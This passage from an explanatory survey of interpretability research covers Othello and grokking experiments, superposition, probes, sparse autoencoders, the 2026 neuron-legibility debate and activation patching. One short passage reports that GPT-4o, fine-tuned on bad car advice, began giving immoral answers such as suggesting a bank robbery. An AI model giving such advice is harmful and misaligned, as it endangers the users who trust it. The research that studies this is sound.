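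In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99 percent accuracy, and found that the models learned very similar board features. They consider this much stronger evidence for a board model than the earlier work. The similarity across models makes it unlikely that the board features are a quirk of one network. But high decoding accuracy can't settle the argument about local rules, because many narrow rules could also produce a reliable activation for "B4 is mine". Editing that activation would then change the predicted moves in the same way.

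### Addition by rotation

Researchers have explained a network's method more completely for a simpler task, addition modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock, but with numbers that run from 0 to 112 before starting again, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Each number was a separate token with a random starting vector, so the network started with no information that 6 comes after 5.

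The trained network treated each number as an angle. For a number *a*, its token vector contained cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k* sets how far each step of 1 turns around the circle. The network's later parts then combined these values in the way a standard trigonometric identity describes:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

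To score a possible answer *c*, the network in effect rotated back by *c*:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

The result is largest, at 1, when *c* is the right answer, because the total rotation is then zero or a whole number of turns.

Adding 9 and 5 on a twelve-hour clock illustrates the steps. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1, and 5 is at 150 degrees, with cosine −0.866 and sine 0.5. The first identity gives 0·(−0.866) − (−1)·0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1)·(−0.866) + 0·0.5 = 0.866. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The score for 2 is 0.5·0.5 + 0.866·0.866 = 1, the score for 3 is 0.866, and the score for 8, on the opposite side of the clock from 2, is −1.

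With 113 positions and a single value of *k*, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. If *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 make 112, one short of a full turn. The network used five values, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would get 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would get about 1.4.

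Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output scores. The network's error clearly increased when they removed any one of the five frequencies, but fell by 70 percent when they removed everything except the five, so the rest of the output was mostly noise. They also found that 433 of the 512 hidden units mainly followed a single frequency.

Nobody gave the network this method, and as with the counting and comparing networks, the task alone doesn't determine which method a network uses. Zhong and colleagues (2023), as described in *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), found that some transformers add by rotation, which they call the "Clock" algorithm, while others use a less familiar method called "Pizza". *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that one network can use several methods in parallel.

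### The mechanism forms before the test score jumps

The addition network soon got all its training pairs right but did badly on pairs outside the training set. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on those other pairs rose sharply to almost 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Judging by accuracy alone, the network seems to have found the rule suddenly.

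Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used, they could look for them in earlier versions of the network. They measured the error on the training pairs after removing those frequencies from the output, which shows how well the network does without rotation. They also measured the error after removing everything except those frequencies, which shows how well rotation works alone.

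| Epochs | Error without the five frequencies | Error with only the five frequencies | Ordinary error on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

At first, the network memorised the training pairs. Then, for about 8,000 epochs, it relied more and more on rotation for pairs it already got right, while its ordinary scores hardly changed. The test score jumped only when the memorised answers faded. He and colleagues found a similar delay in Pythia's choice of verbs.

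Training included weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights and which Rumelhart and his co-authors also used in their family-tree network. The rotation mechanism needs smaller weights than a memorised list of answers, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks in this study did not grok. With enough training data, test accuracy rose without a delay. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that models with fixed random features, which cannot learn new ones in their hidden layers, do not grok on tasks of this kind. This supports the view that the jump in test accuracy depends on new internal representations.

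Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which frequencies to look for, and they say they cannot predict when a jump will happen.

### Accurate orbits without the law of gravitation

Success on new examples doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the law behind them. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true values (an R² above 0.9999).

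Newton's law explains these orbits by a force that depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance *r* between them:

F = G·m₁·m₂/r²

Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict the force on a planet, giving it the true force for some of the positions. They then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method that had direct access to the masses, relative positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time, so the failure wasn't due to the formula search or a lack of examples.

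A planet's mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so a network can't reasonably be expected to infer the mass from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two true force values from every test system in the extra training data. Only the distance varied within a system, but the network still did not recover the force law.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *From Kepler to Newton*. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. The token vectors start out random, so the vectors for neighbouring intervals are initially no more alike than those for distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that, in the trained network, a linear probe could recover a coordinate from its token vector with an R² of only about 0.86, which turned a circular orbit into a blurred cloud. A network can't calculate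 a force from distance if it doesn't represent distances accurately, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it might store positions in a nonlinear form that a linear probe would miss.

Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding random noise so that small errors would not build up. These networks predicted orbits well. Those that could see the last 100 positions represented the shape and orientation of the ellipse, which is how Johannes Kepler described orbits in the seventeenth century, before Newton explained them. They still did not represent the force precisely. A network represented the force clearly only when it could see just two positions.

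| Positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |

Newton's laws show why two positions make such a difference. If **r** is the planet's position relative to the sun and Δ*t* is a short time step, then

r(next) ≈ 2·r(now) − r(previous) + acceleration·(Δt)²

Suppose a planet moves around a circle of radius 1 at a speed of 1. It is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 time units ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). If no force acted on it, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity gives it an acceleration of (−1, 0), which adds (−0.04, 0) and brings it to (0.980, 0.199), back on the circle. A network that is given only two positions has to calculate something like this correction, while one that is given 100 can fit an ellipse to them and follow it.

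The reply weakens the suggestion that transformers can't represent the law of gravitation. But Liu and colleagues got the force to appear by choosing a restriction that matches Newton's equation, and their networks predicted orbits more accurately when given more positions. They also simplified the task by giving every system the same central mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Their evidence comes only from probes, and they did not alter the network's representation of the force to see whether the predicted orbit changed.

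Vafa and colleagues' main finding still holds. A network trained to predict orbits does not need Newton's law if the ellipse is enough to predict them. Similarly, a network trained to predict legal moves may not need to represent every disc on the board.

### The same output from a tidy or a messy network

Even when two networks do exactly the same thing, one may be much better organised inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) compared networks with the same output and found that those trained by gradient descent were internally disorganised. They call this a fractured entangled representation. In a fractured representation, information that belongs together is split into separate, redundant pieces. The pieces are entangled if they also affect behaviour that should be independent of them.

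For example, suppose a network has to copy a number *x* to two outputs. A tidy network could use one hidden unit for *x* and connect it to both outputs, while a fractured network could use two separate units for *x*, each connected to one output. Both networks give the same outputs, but changing one of the fractured network's two units makes its copies differ. If the network must also copy an unrelated number, *z*, it could use one hidden unit for *x* + *z* and another for *x* − *z*. The outputs would still be correct, because half the sum of the two units is *x* and half their difference is *z*, but changing either unit would change both numbers.

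*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states the idea in general terms. Two representations can be equivalent on all observed data and still respond differently to an intervention.

Kumar and colleagues argue against what they call representational optimism, the belief that representations improve as networks get larger, and cite Huh and colleagues' work on convergence as an example. Their own hypothesis is about a tendency, though, and the addition network shows that gradient descent doesn't always produce disorganised representations. Most of its hidden units followed a single frequency each, and almost everything outside the five frequencies was dispensable. The network calculated the same sum at all five frequencies, and this repetition helped to separate the right answer from near misses, though it might look like fracturing. Weight decay also helped to organise the network.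 If training had stopped after 5,000 epochs, the network would have contained a partly formed rotation mechanism mixed with memorised answers.

### From small networks to large models

The Othello and addition experiments show that training can produce a variable that nobody programmed and on which the network's output depends. The researchers could show this because they knew what to look for. Li and colleagues needed the true board for every list of moves to train their probes, and the rules of Othello to score their edits. Researchers have no comparable correct answers for most of what a language model might represent, such as the tone of a letter or a character's motives in a story.

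The tasks also gave the networks little to learn beyond one compact structure. Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks, and that analysing even the addition network took much manual work. Philosophers have still drawn on grokking in the debate about language models. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take it as a sign that training can lead to something more sophisticated than counting which words occur together. They point out that networks become simpler internally just as they start to succeed on new examples. This is good evidence that such a change is possible, but few questions people ask a language model can be answered with a rule as short as addition on a clock.

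Li and colleagues left open whether a language model that had read game transcripts among other text would form a similar board. Yuan and Søgaard's result doesn't answer this, because they trained their models on Othello specifically. Vafa and colleagues tried their orbit task on three general-purpose models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they supplied 450 positions and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor, even though the models' training text included plenty of physics. The test was small, and because it used only the models' answers, it can't show whether their activations encoded the force.

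## Reading trained models: neurons, probes and sparse features

Researchers can record a language model's activations on many inputs and look for patterns, even without a known right answer to check against. The oldest approach is to take one neuron at a time, find the inputs that activate it most, and see what they have in common.

### Neurons with one meaning and neurons with several

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Józefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the review so far was positive or negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified film reviews from another source with 92.3 percent accuracy, compared with 92.9 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. The unit presumably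 formed because pleased and angry customers write different words, so tracking sentiment helps predict the next character.

Researchers found other clear cases in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google released in 2014. Some of its units each respond to curves at a particular angle, and together they cover all angles. According to *Curve Detectors*, these units have no meaningful second function. They also respond weakly to edges and corners, but that follows from how the network detects curves.

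The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives three conditions for a neuron to represent the concept "blue". Its activation should be high whenever the word is "blue", it should be near zero otherwise, and changing it should push the model's output towards or away from blue things. The first two conditions concern whether the neuron encodes the concept, and the third concerns whether the network uses it.

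Many neurons respond to several different kinds of things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples from the image classifier ResNet50. One neuron responds strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds.

A neuron can be polysemantic even when the network has enough units to represent each feature separately. In the earlier example of a network that copies two numbers, the hidden units for *x* + *z* and *x* − *z* each respond to both numbers. The network has as many units as numbers, so it loses no information, but it uses different axes from the ones an observer would expect. Activation functions such as ReLU make this less likely because they act on each unit separately, but they don't rule it out.

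Superposition is a more troublesome explanation for polysemanticity. It is the hypothesis that the network stores more features than it has dimensions. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that people often confuse this hypothesis with polysemanticity itself, which is what researchers observe in neurons.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two units and has to store three features, A, B and C. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

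A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866), C = (−0.5, −0.866)

When several features are active, the layer's activation is the sum of their directions. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each entry of the activation by the matching entry of that feature's direction, adds up the products and applies a ReLU.

| Active features | Activation | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
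| A and B | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings of −0.5 in the first row are interference, which occurs because the directions of the inactive features B and C overlap with A's. The ReLU removes this interference, so the layer stores any single feature without error. When two features are active, each halves the other's reading. When all three are active, they cancel out and the next layer receives only zeros.

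Whether sharing dimensions reduces the network's error depends on how often features are active together. If each is active on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active on only 0.03 percent of inputs, and the average squared error from sharing is about 0.00015. If the network instead gave A and B a dimension each and ignored C, its squared error would be 1 whenever C was active, or 0.01 on average, which is more than 60 times as much. But if each feature were active half the time, the average error would be about 0.56 with sharing and 0.5 with C ignored.

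In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on a problem like this. The networks stored only as many features as they had dimensions when features were often active, but stored more when features were rarely active. In the second case, the features' directions formed regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons.

A pentagon introduces a new kind of mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with two neurons that hold five concepts. If "dog" and "heart" are active together, the network might treat the combination as "apple". Suppose "apple" lies between the other two, 72 degrees from each. The sum of "dog" and "heart" then points in exactly the same direction as "apple". The reading for "apple" is 0.62, though it is inactive, and the readings for "dog" and "heart" are only 0.19 each.

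Large models have room for far more features. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically interfere by only about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Even if 100 other features are active at full strength, their combined interference with a reading is typically about 0.16, compared with 1 for a feature that is present. The space can therefore hold many times more than 4,096 features, as long as only a small fraction are active at once.

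In the three-feature layer, the first unit responds positively to feature A and negatively to B and C. An observer who studied this unit alone would find a confusing mixture, but someone who knew the direction of B could easily read B from the layer.

### Linear probes

A linear probe searches for such a direction with the help of labelled examples. Given an activation **h**, it estimates the probability that a property is present:

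p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the probe's weights **w** and bias *b* while the model's weights stay fixed. The learned vector **w** is the probe's direction. If **h** = (1, 2), **w** = (−1, 2) and *b* = −1, then **w**·**h** + *b* = 2, and the probe gives a probability of about 88 percent.

High accuracy can mean that the model had already computed the property, but the probe may instead have learned to compute it from simpler information. A linear probe on 4,096 dimensions can nearly always fit any labels on 4,097 activations, so its accuracy on its training examples is very weak evidence about the model. Researchers therefore test probes on new sentences, but these contain many of the same words. A model's activations usually encode which word it has just read, so a probe for nouns could memorise that "table" and "river" are nouns.

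Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word a random label and kept it the same in every sentence. The model could not have learned these labels during training, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang then defined a probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

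They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with parts of speech as the real task. A linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer both reached about 97 percent. On the random labels, the linear probe reached about 71 percent and the hidden-layer probe about 93 percent. The hidden layer hardly helped with parts of speech but made the probe much better at memorising. The linear probe's 97 percent is therefore better evidence about ELMo than the hidden-layer probe's, although even the linear probe could memorise a lot.

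The other common check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. Zhang and Bowman (2018) did this in *Language Modeling Teaches You More than Translation Does* and found that probes on untrained networks did strikingly well on tasks such as predicting parts of speech. An untrained network still mixes each word with its neighbours in a consistent way, and a probe with enough examples can learn the task from that mixture. With less training data, the probes no longer did well on untrained networks. Li and colleagues' probes for Othello pass this check, because they made far more errors on an untrained network than on the trained one.

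A control task measures how much a probe can learn by itself, while probing an untrained network measures how much of the information was available before training. Neither check shows that the probe has found the property it is meant to detect. If sentences with plural subjects were always longer in the data, a probe for plurals might be measuring length. This ambiguity is a particular problem for probes meant to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true.

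A probe can also miss information that the network represents. Linear probes failed to read discs as black or white from Othello-GPT because the network stored them as "mine" or "yours". Researchers have to decide what to look for before they train a probe, and nobody has a complete list of what a language model might represent.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate features without labels. It takes in an activation **x** from the model and tries to reproduce it, under a rule that encourages it to use few features at a time. First it computes how active each feature *i* is, then it adds up the features' directions **d**ᵢ in those amounts:

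fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here **e**ᵢ is the direction the autoencoder uses to detect feature *i*, *b*ᵢ is that detector's bias, and **c** is a constant vector. The number of features, *n*, is usually much larger than the number of dimensions. Training then reduces the following sum over a great many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)

The first term is the squared distance between the real activation and the copy, so it penalises inaccuracy. The second term penalises every active feature in proportion to its strength. It includes the length of each direction, ‖**d**ᵢ‖, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making the *f* values tiny and the directions very long. The constant λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and a shorter description.

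The three features at 120 degrees show why the second term is necessary. The activation (1, 0) equals A alone, but it also equals 2A + B + C, because A + B + C is zero. Both descriptions are exact, but with λ = 0.1, the second term is 0.1 for A alone and 0.4 for 2A + B + C, so training favors A alone. The total loss is slightly lower still when A has a coefficient of 0.95 instead of 1, because the second term falls by more than the error rises. Autoencoders of this kind therefore tend to understate how active their features are, and later designs use other ways to limit the number of active features.

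The sparsity penalty can also make the autoencoder learn features that the model doesn't have. Suppose a model represents "red" and "triangle" along perpendicular directions of length 1. The penalty for describing a red triangle is 2λ with both features, but only 1.41λ with a single "red triangle" feature. If red triangles are common and the list has space, adding the combined feature lowers the autoencoder's total penalty. A feature's presence on the list is therefore evidence that it shortens descriptions of the model's activations, but more evidence is needed to show that the model treats it as a unit.

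In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer. They obtained more than 4,000 features from its 512 neurons, according to *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026). Most of the features were much easier to describe than the neurons.

In 2024, Anthropic scaled this up to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. Its researchers trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese and Greek, and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. Others responded to errors in code, to secrecy and to flattery.

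About 65 percent of the 34 million features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that were. The autoencoders accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations, and what the rest contains is unclear. The list of features was also incomplete. Claude could name all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them. It is hard to say how many features the model itself has, because the features found depended on the size of the autoencoder. A single feature for San Francisco in the smallest autoencoder became eleven narrower ones in the largest.

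### Random networks and practical tests

Researchers usually judge a long list of features automatically. One language model reads examples of text that activate a feature and writes a description of it. Another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature, and the accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues ran this procedure on Pythia models whose weights they replaced with random numbers. In many cases, the features scored about as well as those from trained models, and the autoencoders reproduced the activations about as accurately. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its interpretable features can't be concepts it formed. Heap and colleagues suggest that the text itself may already have this sparse structure, and that a random network preserves most of it. For example, a random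 network can have a direction that is active on the word "bridge" because the word has its own vector.

This applies the untrained-network check for probes to a new setting, and it undermines claims that rest on average scores. But it doesn't show that all features from trained models are artefacts. Heap and colleagues accept that some clearly come from learned computation, and a direction that responds to both a bridge's name and a picture of it would be hard to explain by random weights.

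Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests from a model's activations (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, 2025). An ordinary linear probe did almost perfectly, even on kinds of request that were missing from its training data. No single autoencoder feature was good enough. A probe that combined about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. The team then gave research on autoencoders a lower priority.

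Chris Potts of Stanford University makes a similar complaint in *Methodological disaster zone*. He notes that autoencoders do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, which tests how well methods detect concepts in a model and use them to steer it. He adds that training autoencoders depends more on judgment than on systematic method.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to autoencoders, because the probe receives labelled examples of the property in question. An autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows which property matters. For example, after OpenAI trained GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance, the model also gave immoral answers on unrelated subjects, such as suggesting a bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) used an autoencoder to look for features that had become more active. It found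 several, which it calls "misaligned persona" features, and one of them controlled the behaviour more than any other.

By 2026, few researchers expected one autoencoder to find all of a model's concepts, but the method was still widely used, including in the crosscoders that track features through training. Other researchers turned to different methods. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire, a startup that develops interpretability tools, describe a shift from autoencoders to studying the geometric structure of activations. Some of their colleagues returned to studying neurons.

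### "Neural networks are already clean"

On 15 October 2026, Goodfire's Nick Cammarata published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that most neurons are legible. He calls this a working hypothesis. He had helped establish the opposite view as a co-author of *Zoom In* (2020), which made InceptionV1's "cat and car" neuron famous. In 2023, he also started a project at OpenAI that could explain only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons.

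Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, which cat faces share with the fronts of cars seen at an angle. A feature shared by cats and cars would be weak evidence by itself, because any two things have something in common, but the V shape also explains other responses. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes inhibit it. *Zoom In* also listed cat legs among the things that activate the neuron, and a V shape fits those less obviously. On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

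His broader evidence from images comes from retraining InceptionV1. He could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of the original. He then trained new versions of the same size on the same data, with architectural improvements that other researchers had devised to help deep layers learn. He finds 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons in these versions easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If superposition explained mixed neurons, the smaller networks should have had to pack more unrelated things together. This is a good test because the two explanations predict different results, but it relies on Cammarata's own judgement of what is easy to interpret.

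*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), an earlier paper, is harder to reconcile with his account. It used sparse autoencoders to split some of the network's polysemantic neurons into cleaner features, and found curve detectors that were missing among the individual neurons. Cammarata attributes the messiness of InceptionV1 to architectural problems that overloaded its later layers, but this paper studied the early ones.

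For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. Each neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he examines each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its range step by step. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Its final range looks arbitrary to anyone who hasn't seen the intermediate steps. Other cases make sense when examined with better tools. In an excerpt that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata describes a neuron that responded to "pr" and, strangely, to some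 encoded web addresses. He decoded the addresses and found that they contained words with "pr".

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) offers some theoretical support for the idea that training can produce specialised neurons. It studies networks whose inputs fall into clusters, each with its own rule for the right answer. Many hidden units came to respond mainly to one cluster, although the networks received no cluster labels. Language is far less neatly divided, so the result shows a possible mechanism but doesn't show how common it is in language models.

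### Replies to Cammarata

Some people at OpenAI were enthusiastic about the essay, and one thought it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, as *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote the papers on addition and on "mine" and "yours", found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall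 picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he objects that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic.

This objection matters for the headline numbers. Mowshowitz points out that the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent isn't a like-for-like comparison. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 of that model's neurons. Chance could shift a figure from that sample by about four percentage points, so almost all of the change must come from better tools, a more generous standard, or both. Cammarata concedes that the share depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as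 one thing.

Nanda also doubts that readable neurons would give a complete picture, because a neuron with a plain meaning can contribute to something quite different when it is active together with others.

Even if each neuron stood for exactly one concept, there would still be superposition in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and all of them write to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions. At most 1,600 directions can be perpendicular to one another in that space, so the neurons' outputs have to overlap. The stream would still hold far more concepts than dimensions, and anyone reading it would have to separate them.

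In November, two follow-ups measured some of what the essay had reported as impressions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, that neurons in language models are sparse, easy to describe briefly and predictable. They test written descriptions by using them to predict when a neuron will be active. They also compare neurons with random directions, a kind of baseline that Heap and colleagues found missing in work on autoencoders. They describe one exception, a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes.

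The other follow-up, from outside Goodfire, is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post on Anthropic's alignment blog. Shone and Dunlap study both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. They find that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions.

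One of their examples shows that whether a neuron counts as mixed can depend on whether it is defined by its inputs or by its effect on the output. A neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs are as mixed as those of the neuron for lipstick and wild boars, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

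## Changing activations to test whether a network uses them

Probes and sparse autoencoders show what information a network encodes. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers change activations and check whether the output changes as they predicted. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network's internal structure explains its behaviour only when observed effects on the output confirm what the structure does.

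Neural networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can observe every activation exactly, repeat any run and intervene at any point.

### Patching, steering and ablation

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. The sentence openings "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" need different verbs.

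1. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and save its activations. This is the clean run. Suppose "are" scores 3 points more than "is".
2. Run the model on "The key to the cabinet". This is the altered run. Suppose "are" now scores 2 points less than "is".
3. Repeat the altered run, but at one layer and one token position, replace the activation with the saved one. The later layers then compute as usual.
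4. Compare the scores again. Suppose "are" now leads by 2.

The share of the difference that the copied activation restores is

(patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (2 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 0.8.

Researchers can repeat this patching at every layer and position to find which activations carry the subject's number (singular or plural) to the verb. The two texts should differ only in the property being studied, because patching transfers everything that differs between them.

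Researchers can also copy activations in the other direction, from the altered run into the clean one, to test whether the clean answer depends on the activation they replace. The two tests can give different results. If two positions both carry the subject's number and either is enough, copying the activation at one position into the altered run may restore "are", while replacing the activation at one position in the clean run leaves the answer unchanged.

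Steering adds a chosen direction **v** to an activation **h**, with a strength α:

h ← h + αv

The direction might come from a probe, from a sparse feature, or from subtracting the average activation for singular subjects from the average for plural ones. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the final residual stream was (1, 2) and the model gave "be" 95 percent and "eat" 5 percent. Steering with **v** = (−1, −1) and α = 1 moves the stream to (0, 1) and lowers "be" to 73 percent. With α = 2, "be" drops to 27 percent, making "eat" more likely. But half of all directions would make "eat" more likely than "be" here if α were large enough, so an effect at high strength is weak evidence that the network uses the direction, unless random directions of the same length fail to produce it.

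Ablation removes information from a network's activations, for example by setting a unit to zero or to its average over many inputs. Nanda and colleagues used ablation when they deleted frequencies from the addition network. If an ablation doesn't change the network's output, the network may still use the information, because another unit may carry a copy.

### How an attribution graph works

All of these methods require a guess about which activation to change. Attribution graphs supply such guesses for one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced these graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

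The method starts by replacing the model's hidden units with features that are easier to interpret. These features come from a transcoder, which predicts the output of a layer's hidden units from their input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reproduces a single activation. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The version for Haiku had 30 million features.

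The replacement is only a rough copy. The best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions. When studying a particular prompt, the researchers therefore fix attention to the pattern it had in the original model and add correction terms, called error nodes, for whatever the features miss. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives exactly the original output for that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the copy works in the same way.

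In the graph, each feature is a node, and the influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activation times the weight of the connection between them. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection weight of 0.6 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 1.2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 0.5 and an error node contributes 0.3, the total input to "say Austin" is 2.0, and the 15 percent from the error node is unexplained.

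A full graph can have millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about 90 percent of the nodes, which loses 20 percent of the behaviour that the graph explains. They then group similar features by hand and label the groups. Because the graph describes the copy, they test it by changing the same features in the original model.

### From Dallas to Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answered "Austin". It could have first identified the state as Texas and then named its capital, or it could have used a direct link between Dallas and Austin learned from similar sentences in its training data. The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin", and other connections ran directly from Dallas to Austin.

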